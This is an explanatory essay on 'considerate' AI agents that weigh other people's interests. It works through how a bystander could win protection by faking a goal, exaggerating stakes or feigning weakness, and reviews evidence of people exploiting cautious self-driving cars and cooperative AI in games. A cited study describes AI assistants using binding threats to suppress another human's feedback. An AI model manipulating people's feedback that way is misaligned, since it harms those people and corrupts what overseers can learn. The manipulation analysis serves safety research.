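The expected-value formula rewards the agent for helping people as well as for avoiding harm, and a large benefit to one person can make up for harm to another. The worst-case formula uses only the possible value function that gives the lowest result, however improbable that function is. The no-credit formula doesn't reward the agent for making someone better off than they were at the start, so the agent can't offset one person's loss with another's gain.

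Alamdari and colleagues use an example to compare these formulas. Six agents, who each enter by a different door, take turns playing with a doll, and the first to play decides where to leave it. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, the expected-value formula makes the first agent leave the doll close to the majority. The worst-case formula makes it minimise the distance to the doll for the agent furthest away. Under the no-credit formula, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would hurt agent 6. When it considers only its own future, it leaves the doll at its own door. With no extra reward, it takes the doll with it when it leaves.

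All these formulas can also give an agent a reason to put off finishing. If other people's values are negative, the agent can avoid the final penalty by never reaching a final state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the expected-value formula when there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent has some way to finish with certainty.

### Different weights for different people

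The agent can also have a separate caring coefficient for each person. In one example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner, agent 2, loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. If agent 1's coefficient for the owner is 0, it crosses the garden. At 1, it walks around. At 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence to stop agent 3 from crossing, which agent 1 would count as 20 × 10 = 200 points of harm. Agent 3 then has to take the longer path. A bystander who convinced the agent that she would lose more than she really would could put third parties at a similar disadvantage.

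The earlier 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, gives a formula for protecting whoever would be worst off. It multiplies each person's expected value by that person's caring coefficient and rewards the agent according to the lowest result. This differs from the worst-case formula, which uses the worst possibility on the list rather than the person who is worst off on average. When values are positive, a higher caring coefficient makes a person look better off, so it can reduce the protection she gets, whereas it increases her protection when values are negative, as in the step-counting experiments.

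The coefficients also have to correct for any differences in the scale of agents' rewards. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may be large and that suitable coefficients may be hard to find.

### Kitchens and keys

Their main comparison uses a shared kitchen where every action carries a one-point penalty. Each pair of numbers below gives the considerate agent's extra steps, then the next cook's. Extra steps are those beyond what each would need if they started from the original state and ignored everyone else. Both coefficients are 1.

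| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Own future tasks as well | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Expected value to the next cook | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the considerate agent takes one step to close the fridge, which keeps the remaining food from spoiling. An agent that considers only its own future would do the same. In the peanut task, that agent cleans the kitchen, but the next cook has an allergy the agent doesn't share and needs the kitchen disinfected. In the salt task, it uses the high shelf, so the next cook, who is shorter, needs an extra step. In the cookie task, turning on the oven early saves the next cook two steps.

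The row for future tasks uses a simplified version of Krakovna and colleagues' method, without the comparison to inaction. Comparing the rows therefore tests whose abilities the agent takes into account, but gives little evidence of how their full method would perform.

The other main test, Craft-World, is a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents must each make a box, one after the other. Each collects materials, takes the only key, uses it to enter a factory, and leaves by a door at the far end. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make a box. Once α₂ rises above 0, the first agent puts the key back on its way out, which helps the second agent a great deal at little or no loss to itself. At higher values, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the second agent. In the published version's plots, this extra help lowers the two agents'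 average reward. According to the 2021 preprint, this is because the first agent loses 12 points by leaving extra wood at the factory, while the second agent could fetch the wood itself and lose no more than that.

The preprint also covers agents that act at the same time. Waiting until the end makes no sense if someone else needs a tool now, so the agent receives a share of the others' rewards at every step:

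α₁ × own reward + the sum, over the other agents, of α × expected reward at this step

This formula uses probabilities over reward functions, not value functions. It also assumes that everyone else follows a fixed policy. In the test, both agents enter Craft-World together and have to share the key.

| α₂ | Considerate agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
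| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. It loses 8 points by letting the other agent use the key first, and the other agent gains 8, so it does that only when α₂ exceeds 1. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from caring very slightly about the other agent, and caring more only changes which agent waits.

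### Plans that leave other people's goals within reach

The same group worked on this problem in symbolic planning, which describes the world as a list of facts that actions make true or false. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) distinguish damage to people's goals from damage to their plans. A plan has a goal side effect if someone could reach a goal before the plan was carried out but can't afterwards. It has a policy side effect if it stops a particular way of reaching a goal from working, even if another way remains.

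In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. If the truck takes the direct route, it cuts off a beaver from a tree and a pile of wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, though the raccoon must take a different route from the one it had planned. This better plan has one goal side effect, the lost wood, and two policy side effects.

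Klassen and colleagues score a plan by adding up a weight for every pair of agent and goal that it puts out of reach. They find the plan with the lowest score by turning the whole question into an ordinary planning problem with costs:

1. The planner first finds actions that achieve the robot's own goal.
2. It then makes a copy of the resulting state.
3. Starting from that copy, it tries to achieve another agent's goal with that agent's own actions. Success costs nothing, and giving up costs the weight of that goal.
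4. It returns to the copy and does the same for the next goal on the list.

The planner in effect solves everyone's problem along with the robot's, and the complete solution with the lowest total penalty begins with a plan for the robot that does the least weighted damage. To protect plans instead of goals, the planner works backwards through each known plan to find the conditions under which the rest of that plan would still succeed, then checks whether any of them hold. To minimise changes in general, it adds a one-point penalty for every changed fact that the goal didn't require to change.

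Tests of these methods used the wildlife example and adapted versions of three standard planning problems, with all weights set to 1. The totals below cover the ten distinct problems and exclude two copies padded with irrelevant objects.

| Type of plan | Other agents' plans blocked, out of 52 | Other agents' goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changes to the world | 33 | 4 |
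| Fewest blocked plans | 11 | not reported |
| Fewest blocked goals | not reported | 1 |

Minimising change was a poor way to protect others. In one floor-painting problem, it even blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly worked much better, but planning took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. The exact totals mean little because the problems were so small, and Klassen and colleagues hesitate to draw general conclusions from them.

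Their method also looks only one goal ahead, and it assumes that the others wait until the robot has finished.

### Later versions

In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present the same formulas as a contribution to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems respect diverse values. They argue that an agent need not adopt other people's preferences, as long as it pursues its own goals in a way that adds to everyone's welfare. They also suggest letting a group vote on a shared value function, or giving larger caring coefficients to people with lower expected returns, though the larger coefficients would give people another reason to appear badly off.

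Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, combine a penalty for side effects with a reward for helping. Their agent invents random reward functions, learns from its own experience how valuable each situation is under them, and applies those values to the other person's position. It doesn't try to find out what that person wants, because the researchers consider other people's rewards hard to obtain or infer. The tests recreate a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a drowning child. With the full reward, the agent rescued the trapped person in at least 99.5% of runs, compared with at most 0.3% when it had only the side-effect penalty, and it still spared vats when nobody was inside. The agent doesn't use a list of goals, so acting out a false goal would not mislead it directly, but someone could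 still mislead it by standing where she appeared to need help.

In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) weigh the cost of a plan against the number of facts it changes. In one satellite problem, raising the plan's cost from 9 to 12 reduced the changes from 8 to 3. Their measure counts changes whether or not anyone minds them.

Work on language models also uses penalties for harming others. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents grant each other favours that can damage the work of absent teams. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share of trap requests that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced how often agents granted favours, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less.

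### Where a posterior would enter

In both *Be Considerate* and *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, the designer supplies the beliefs about other people. In most of the *Be Considerate* experiments, Alamdari and colleagues trained the other agents first and then gave their value functions to the considerate agent. It usually knew for certain which value function applied, and otherwise chose among a handful at most. It never watched the other agents to find out, and in the version where agents take turns it could not have, because the others move only after it has finished.

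The preprint suggests that designers might get the probabilities by watching the environment, by simulation or by crowdsourcing. It warns that mistakes could produce a policy that only appears to protect people, and the published version adds that an inaccurate distribution may lead to harmful behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues likewise use equal probabilities for future tasks and leave learning better ones from human feedback to later work.

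The robot in the hall has one bystander to consider and a list of places she might be going. It could use one value function for each goal and take the probabilities from its goal recognizer. The expected-value formula would then become:

F = the sum, over goals g, of P(g | her walk so far) × V_g(s′)

None of these papers makes that substitution. Klassen and colleagues come closest by pointing out that the weight on each pair of agent and goal could be the probability that this agent acts next and has this goal. The robot's best plan would then be the one most likely to keep the next person's goal achievable. A recognizer's posterior could supply these weights without any other change to the method.

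Some researchers infer other agents' rewards from behaviour. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) lists inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for this, among its topics. Its agent pursues its own goal while showing consideration for another agent. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) find that they can reliably separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others if they observe the agents in varied groups.

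The bystander can change P(g | her walk so far) by using the methods of planners that hide an agent's destination. She can't change V_g, which depends on the map, or the caring coefficients, which the designer sets. A mail-room experiment in *Be Considerate* suggests how much changing this probability could achieve. Five agents may later need a key, and each is equally likely to be the next. The considerate agent can leave the key in Room 1, which two of them can enter; in Room 2, which four can enter; or in a distant common area open to all. Its extra reward is α₂ times the probability that the next agent can get the key. As α₂ rises from 1 to 5 to 25, the considerate agent chooses Room 1, then Room 2, then the common area.

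Only agent E is shut out of Room 2, so the considerate agent values the common area α₂ × P(E) more than Room 2. With P(E) at 0.2, the difference is 1 point when α₂ is 5 and 5 points when α₂ is 25. If E could behave in a way that raised P(E) to 1, the difference would also be 5 points with α₂ still at 5, so a convincing act would help E as much as a fivefold increase in the caring coefficient.

The result would differ under the other formulas. Under the worst-case formula, a goal counts fully as long as its probability is above zero. A recognizer that uses the Boltzmann formula never reduces a probability to exactly zero, so the bystander would gain nothing by changing the posterior over her goals. The drawback is that the robot must consider every goal on its list, however unlikely. Under the worst-off formula, she could benefit from a false goal if it made her appear to be the person with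 the poorest prospects. Under the no-credit formula, the result would depend on where the robot started. If the corridor was clear at first, the bystander could give the robot a reason to stay out of it. If the robot was already blocking it, moving away would earn no reward because it would count as an improvement on the starting state.

Alamdari and colleagues assume that other agents follow fixed policies, which keeps the learning problem manageable. A bystander who chooses her route based on what the robot will conclude from it does not have a fixed policy in that sense, because she will change her route if the designer changes the formula.

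## How acting out a false goal can win protection

A bystander who chooses her path to mislead the robot about her goal can get protection that an honest walk would not have won her. No published experiment appears to test this directly by pairing a considerate agent with someone acting out a false goal. The hall example illustrates how it would work. It uses Masters and Sardina's simplified recognizer to calculate the robot's beliefs about her goal, and the expected-value formula from Alamdari and colleagues to turn those beliefs into a reward. The payoffs are made up.

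### The corridor in numbers

The robot loses 7 points if it stays out of the corridor, because it has to do its job from a worse position. If the corridor is open, the bystander's future is worth 10 points to her whichever goal she has. If the robot blocks it, her future is worth nothing when she needs the depot and only 7 points when she is going to the gate, because she still wants her friend to get through later. She loses a point for each extra step. The two goals have equal priors, both caring coefficients are 1, and the robot picks its position once, after her third step.

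An open corridor is therefore worth 10 points to someone going to the depot and 3 to someone going to the gate. If p is the depot's posterior, the robot leaves the corridor open when

10p + 3(1 − p) > 7

which means when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Her first three steps | Depot's posterior | Points the robot expects to save her | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, north, west | 0.12 | 3.8 | Blocks |
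| North, north, north | 0.50 | 6.5 | Blocks |
| North, north, east | 0.88 | 9.2 | Leaves open |

Suppose she is really going to the gate. If she walks there honestly, the robot blocks the corridor and she loses 3 points. If she steps east, the corridor stays open and she loses only 2, for the two extra steps. Lying therefore leaves her one point better off, but the robot loses 7, so their combined loss rises from 3 to 9. The robot's arithmetic is correct. It gives up 7 points because it expects to save her 9.2, but it saves her only 3.

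Someone who really needs the depot also has to choose her first steps carefully. If she starts with three steps north, which is a good route, the robot blocks the corridor and she loses everything. She can avoid this by stepping east early, which also keeps her on a shortest route to the depot. The robot then sees the same three steps from her as from the liar.

How much deception the gate-goer needs depends on how many points the robot loses by staying out of the corridor. If it lost 6, she could keep the corridor open by walking straight north, because 6.5 is more than 6. She would take no extra steps and would only have to avoid revealing her goal. If the robot lost less than about 3.8, it would leave the corridor open even after she stepped west. If it lost more than about 9.2, one step east would no longer persuade it, and she would have to head straight for the east wall, which takes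 four extra steps to save 3 points. So the false step is worthwhile only when the robot's loss is between 6.5 and 9.2.

Biologists have studied almost the same payoffs in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith devised to model honest signals of need. A donor has some water but can't tell whether a beneficiary is thirsty. The beneficiary can signal thirst, truthfully or not, but signaling lowers its chance of survival. Giving the water away lowers the donor's. Each player also values the other's survival, multiplied by how closely related they are, much as a considerate agent uses a caring coefficient. If we divide the hall's payoffs by ten and set relatedness to 1, the donor should give the water when the chance of thirst is above 4/7.

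In *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), learning agents played this game. In most cases the beneficiary learned not to signal and the donor gave the water anyway, as the robot does when its price is 6. But the bystander in the hall has more reason to lie than the beneficiary, because she has no stake in the robot's job, whereas the beneficiary has a stake in the donor's survival.

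### When a lie pays

In general, acting out a false goal pays when

(chance of protection after the lie − chance of protection after honest behaviour) × value of the protection to her > cost of the lie

In the hall example, the condition is (1 − 0) × 3 > 2. The left side is what the protection is worth given her real goal. The robot's decision depends mostly on the 10 points at stake for the goal she is acting out, so a person with 3 points to lose can get the robot to give up 7.

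With both weights at 1, a robot that knew her real goal would block the corridor only if its own loss from leaving it open exceeded her loss from the block. A lie that reverses this decision must therefore increase their combined loss. The increase is the robot's loss (7) plus the detour (2) minus what she saves (3), or 6.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the advantage of faking as the gain from manipulation minus its cost. In its model, a regulator pays people to choose greener transport and offers more to those who seem reluctant. A keen cyclist could get a bigger subsidy by behaving like a driver, but she would have to give up some of the cycling she prefers. In earlier models, people could simply report a false profile without giving anything up, and the regulator was very easy to exploit.

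Araldo and colleagues made the regulator learn from people's choices instead of their reports. They simulated this with three profiles fitted to London travel data, for which the best subsidies were 0, 0.1 and 0.9 pounds. People who faked a profile lost more than they gained. When the regulator accepted reported profiles at once, people did better by faking than by being honest. Araldo and colleagues also proved that a faker's maximum gain shrinks as the profiles become harder to tell apart, because the faker's choices then have less effect on the regulator's estimate.

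Deception is much easier in the hall than in London. One step raises the posterior from 0.50 to 0.88, and the robot commits immediately, so she doesn't have to keep acting out the false goal.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that agents without enough common interest may have to rely on actions that are too costly to fake. A signal of this kind would stop her. The step east would be one if a gate-goer lost more than 3 points by taking it, and an honest depot-goer need not lose anything. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019), which deals with begging in young animals, supports this by showing that if the cost of a signal can depend on the sender's condition, some honest signallers can even have a negative cost.

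The person is tempted to lie because the robot has a job of its own. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that if an assistant's only aim is to maximise one person's payoffs, an honest message is always best for that person. Such a robot would leave the corridor open for the sake of 3 points, so she would have no reason to pretend.

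Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller with openly conflicting interests. The buyer walks to one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, and eats it. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a later sale. When the apple was within two steps and the orange at least eight away, a buyer that could predict the seller's reasoning took the apple even if it preferred oranges, which kept the later price of oranges down. The buyer was only maximising its total reward over both stages and had not been programmed to deceive. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to conflicting interests combined with an ability to model the other side's reasoning. Because their seller wants the buyer's money, the simulation supports the part of the argument about the bystander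 but does not test the considerate agent.

The false goal also has to be compatible with the real one. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* describes two agents that divide up the work of rearranging blocks. One leaves most of the work to the other by declaring an easier goal than its real one, and it can also gain by inventing a completely different goal. In either case, at least one outcome has to satisfy both the declared and real goals, or the liar may get an agreement that is no use to it. An open corridor meets this condition because it suits both the depot-goer and the gate-goer's friend.

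Nor is there any point in acting out a goal that the robot's choice can't affect. Suttle and colleagues show this with their hostile observer. Their walker works out which obstruction the observer would choose under each belief, and then how much that obstruction would slow her on the way to her real goal. On a map where the observer could obstruct only some of the goals, this planner ignored the others, while planners designed for a passive observer made pointless detours towards them. The bystander can use the same calculation with a friendlier observer:

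robot's position = the one with the highest (sum of P(g) × V_g) − cost to the robot

her result = value of that position for her real goal − cost of her detour

### The same lie under other formulas

Under the worst-case formula, the lowest value on the list is 10 if the corridor is open and 0 if it is blocked, which is the value for a bystander going to the depot. The difference is 10 whichever way the bystander walks, so the robot accepts a loss of 7 to leave the corridor open, and she gains nothing by acting out a false goal.

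But anyone who can edit the list of goals can change how many points the robot will give up to keep the corridor open. If the depot is not on the list, the difference falls to 3 and the robot blocks the corridor. Suppose someone adds an emergency exit beyond the depot, with a value of 10 if the corridor is open and −20 if it is blocked. The robot would then give up as many as 30 points to keep the corridor open, even if nobody used that exit.

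Adding an impossible goal has the opposite effect. Suppose the list includes a vault that nobody can open, worth 0 wherever the robot stands. The lowest value is then 0 whether or not the robot blocks the corridor, so the robot has no reason to leave it open for anyone.

The list of possible goals matters under the expected-value formula too. Suppose it includes the bench at the mouth of the corridor, with the same prior as the other two goals, and blocking the corridor makes no difference to someone going to the bench. North, north, east is as good a start for the bench as for the depot, so each now gets a posterior of about 0.47. The robot expects that leaving the corridor open would save her only 4.9 points, so it blocks the corridor. The lie then fails, but an honest person heading for the depot also loses 10 points if she makes the same three steps.

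The no-credit formula, which caps each value at its starting level, does not stop the bystander from winning protection this way. The corridor is open at the start, so every value is already at its cap of 10, and blocking the corridor still reduces it to 0 or 7. The cap would matter if the bystander wanted extra help. Suppose the robot could give up 3 points to open a shortcut that added 4 points to a depot-goer's future. After the false step, the expected-value formula would credit the robot with 0.88 × 4, or about 3.5 points, so it would open the shortcut. Under the cap, it would get no credit and would leave the shortcut closed.

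### Four kinds of false claim

Acting out a false goal is one of several ways to mislead a considerate agent, and each affects a different part of its calculation.

| Claim | What it changes | Example in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| False goal | The probability of each goal | A gate-goer steps east |
| Exaggerated stakes | How much a person would lose | A gate-goer makes the loss of the corridor look worth 8 points |
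| Feigned weakness | What a person seems able to do | A depot-goer who could use the stairs pretends to limp |
| Hidden goal | Nothing, because the robot has to rely on its priors | A gate-goer walks straight north |

She doesn't have to pretend she is going somewhere else to exaggerate her stakes. If the robot believed that a blocked corridor would set her back 8 points on her way to the gate, it would give up 7 points to keep the corridor open. She can't exaggerate in the hall as described, because the values are fixed in advance. She could if the robot learned the values from what people say or do, and it would have no obvious way to check her claim.

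Such exaggeration can be very damaging. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a system learns from several people's ratings, a single person who misreports can pull the result arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group. AI agents can also misreport to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists an agent misreporting its priority or need for a shared resource as one way that dealings between organisations' AI agents can fail.

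A person can win protection by feigning weakness. Suppose a back staircase also leads to the depot. If the robot blocks the corridor, a depot-goer who can climb the stairs loses only 3 points, while one who can't loses 10. The robot may correctly infer her destination and still give up 7 points because she fakes a limp. Its threshold is again 4/7, now for the probability that she can't climb the stairs. People do sometimes change their behaviour to look needier. Araldo and colleagues cite evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the underemployed.

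Hiding her goal works only if the robot initially gives the false goal enough probability. With equal priors and a threshold of 6 points, walking straight north was enough. If the robot initially believed that nine people in ten go to the gate, the same walk would leave it expecting to save her only 3.7 points, and it would block the corridor. She would then have to deceive it actively by stepping east, which would raise its posterior for the false goal to 0.45 and the expected saving to about 6.2 points, just enough to keep the corridor open.

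The robot can also discover some of these false claims more easily than others. It discovers a false goal when she arrives at the gate, though by then it has already made its sacrifice. It may discover a faked limp if she later runs for a train. It may never discover that she exaggerated the stakes, because it can't see what the corridor was worth to her. If she only hid her goal, there is no false act to discover.

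### Who pays

So far the robot has borne the loss caused by the lie. But suppose the only other place it can stand is in front of a side door, where a man is waiting to leave. If it stands there, it loses 2 points and the man loses 5. The expected-value formula adds these together, so the total loss from keeping the corridor open is still 7 and the bystander's step east still works. The bystander now loses 2 points instead of 3, while the man loses 5 although he hasn't misled anyone.

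The formula for protecting whoever would be worst off doesn't save him. Suppose his future is worth 10 points if the door is clear and 5 if it isn't:

| Her third step | Lowest expected value if the robot blocks the corridor | Lowest expected value if it blocks the door, less its 2 points | Robot blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.2 (hers) | 5 − 2 = 3 | Corridor |
| East | 0.8 (hers) | 5 − 2 = 3 | Door |

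If she had been honest, she would have ended with 7 points and the man with 10. After the lie, she has 8 and he has 5. The robot was trying to protect whoever had the poorest prospects, but it left the man with fewer points than either of them would have had without the lie.

One person's lie can also benefit others. Suppose two people are going to the gate, both want the corridor open, and the robot loses 9 points by leaving it open. If both step west, the robot expects an open corridor to save them 7.7 points in total, so it blocks the corridor. If one steps east, the expected saving rises to 13 points and the robot leaves the corridor open. The liar loses 2 points and her companion loses nothing, so each would rather the other lied. The robot loses 9 points to save the pair an actual total of 6.

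### Changing what someone else's assistant learns

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) argue more broadly, in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, that if an assistant learns its goal from a person's behaviour, anyone who would gain from changing what the assistant does has a reason to interfere with that behaviour. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether an agent might manipulate the human it was learning from, and Ward and colleagues consider the risk from other people's agents neglected.

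In one example, two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant, make vaccines. Each human values a dose of type one at θ and a dose of type two at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The assistants don't know these values. The humans say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can make a binding threat to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's human does best to give in and provide no truthful feedback, so her own assistant can't learn what she wants.

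The robot is learning from the bystander's own behaviour, so she doesn't have to threaten anyone in the hall. An informal summary of the same work defines manipulation as influencing what someone does in a way that leaves them worse off, and her step east still fits that definition. Leaving aside her detour, the robot would have scored 7 by its own formula if she had been honest, because it would have lost nothing on its job and her future would have been worth 7. After her lie, it scores 10 − 7 = 3.

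Ward and colleagues propose that assistants should assume that all humans want similar things. Another team's human then becomes a useful source of information, which an assistant loses if it silences her with a threat. Fifty doses of each type are worth 50 points to anybody, while 90 of type one are worth 90θ, which is better only if θ is above 5/9. Suppose the two humans prefer different types but their values of θ differ by less than 1/18. One value is above 1/2 and the other below it, so both lie between 4/9 and 5/9, and 50 of each is best for both teams. The first assistant can learn this only if it lets the other human speak.

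They acknowledge that the assumption may be false, and that influencing someone may still be worth more than learning from her. When Ward posted the summary on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2022, the researcher Rohin Shah objected that the remedy could only be temporary, because an assistant that has learned all it can about what its human wants no longer has a reason to leave other people alone. The remedy wouldn't work on the bystander even at first, since she already knows what she wants.

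The summary also includes a theorem that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and doesn't mind which kinds of people end up behaving in which ways, an observer can learn nothing about that person's preferences from her behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation happens, as long as the observer can't tell whether it has. The observer can still learn something if some people are easier to push into certain behaviour than others, and the observer knows how their behaviour is being distorted. The hall has such a difference, because stepping east adds two steps to a gate-goer's route and none to a depot-goer's.

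## Evidence that people exploit cautious and cooperative machines

The woman in the hall is imaginary, and real people might not bother to lie to a robot. In experiments, many people do take advantage of machines that give way or cooperate, but usually without deceiving them. A pedestrian who walks out in front of a self-driving car because she knows it will stop is exploiting its caution, even though the car correctly predicts where she is going. The bystander who steps east gets her way because the robot misjudges her destination. A recognizer that detected false goals would therefore stop the bystander from getting her way, but not the pedestrian.

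### Crosswalk chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) uses the game to describe a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crossing. Each does best if the other gives way, but a collision is the worst result for both. On most streets today, the pedestrian gives way even when the law is on her side, because she has more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

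Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, made up some payoffs to illustrate the game. The car's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Car drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

If p is the probability that the car yields, walking is worth p − 1,000(1 − p) to the pedestrian and waiting is worth −1. Walking is better only when p is above 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. Even if the driver stops 99 times out of 100, the pedestrian does better by waiting, because she would lose about 9 points on average by walking. If the car is certain to yield, walking is worth 1 point and she has no reason to wait. The car can't do better by driving on, since that would turn its loss of 1 into a loss of 100.

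Millard-Ball calls the result pedestrian supremacy, in which people cross wherever they like, cyclists take the whole lane, and cars crawl through city centres. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children."

This depends on the cars obeying the law, avoiding risks and having enough distance to brake. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes in its account of Millard-Ball's journal article. Suppose driverless cars always stop, human drivers stop nine times in ten, and pedestrians can't tell them apart. With the payoffs above, about 98% of the cars would have to be driverless before it made sense to step out in front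 of one. Some companies have tested unmarked cars to prevent bullying, according to Şahin and colleagues.

Pedestrian supremacy is one of three futures that Millard-Ball considers, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Cities might instead put up fences, fine jaywalkers and make pedestrians liable for accidents they cause. Or people might keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still frighten pedestrians out of the way. In *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, published in Maclean's, Millard-Ball says that this credible threat of collision gives human drivers an advantage.

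Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, propose giving some driverless cars the same advantage. One type of car in their model puts people outside the car first, and yields to a pedestrian who walks out. The other puts its passengers first and drives on. The pedestrian knows that both types exist but can't tell which one is coming. Walking can make sense for her only if the share of yielding cars is at least

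(e − a) ÷ (c − a)

where a is her payoff from a collision, c her payoff from crossing while the car yields, and e her payoff from waiting. With Şahin and colleagues' numbers this is again 999/1,001, so having slightly more than one assertive car in 500 would keep her on the kerb. But the threat works only because those cars really would rather risk hitting her than stop, which is a lot to accept for the sake of smoother traffic.

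Nobody misrepresents an intention in this model. The pedestrian is unsure about the car, whereas in the hall the robot is unsure about the woman.

### Delivering pizza in virtual reality

Şahin and colleagues tested Millard-Ball's prediction on 36 people. Each wore a headset and walked across a 12-metre-wide virtual street to deliver a pizza. Traffic came in two waves about three seconds apart. Participants could wait until everything had passed or dash through the gap, in front of the first vehicle of the second wave. That vehicle was sometimes driverless and sometimes had a human driver.

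The researchers told participants that driverless cars would always stop for them. Human drivers might stop if the participant signalled by hand, and half of these drivers did. In some trials, participants could earn a bonus point only by crossing early. They were alone or near a police officer, a mother and child who waited, or a person who walked out and stopped the traffic.

The table gives the crossing probabilities that the researchers' statistical model predicted from 860 trials.

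| Condition | Probability of crossing early |
|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 26% |
| Driverless car | 73% |
| No hurry | 35% |
| Bonus for hurrying | 49% |
| Alone | 38% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% |
| Police officer present | 16% |
| Another person crossing | 74% |

A second analysis suggests that the gap between 26% and 73% reflects how likely people thought each car was to stop, rather than a willingness to bully machines. When Şahin and colleagues compared only trials with equal crash risk, the probabilities were 72% for human-driven cars and 71% for driverless ones. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would provide, since the analysis left out 336 trials, including those in which someone crossed in front of a human driver without signalling first. Still, it fits the chicken model well, because in that model the car's reliability matters regardless of whether it has a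 driver.

The officer had a large effect although the threat was mild. He noticed jaywalkers only half the time, and those he stopped lost just their points for that delivery. The high figure for following another person across is less surprising, because that person had already stopped the traffic, so following carried little risk.

Thirty-two of the 36 participants scored as prosocial on a standard questionnaire, so these results didn't require unusually selfish people. But the participants were mostly young, the street looked like a simple video game, and only a few euros were at stake. They also knew the driverless cars' rule from the start, because Şahin and colleagues wanted to imitate pedestrians who had lived with such cars for years. The experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly people would work out the rule themselves. People facing a considerate robot with a published formula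 would likewise already know its rule.

Some evidence also comes from real streets. Şahin and colleagues cite news reports of people obstructing self-driving cars, with behaviour ranging from rude gestures to pointing a gun, and a field study in which some people deliberately stepped in front of a car that only appeared to be driverless. Some of this behaviour came from curiosity and some from hostility. None of these people needed to mislead the car about where they were going.

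### Taking a kind machine's money

Economic games measure exploitation more precisely because players know exactly what each choice costs the other side. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person played one game once, for money, against either an anonymous human or an AI agent. In the main experiments, the agent copied the choices of earlier human players, so it was about as cooperative as a person.

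In the Trust game, the first player can stop, leaving each player with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player, who can give each player 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both choose at the same time, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Chicken has the same structure as the street crossing, with mutual defection as the worst result. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner gives a player 50 points instead of 100.

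| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |

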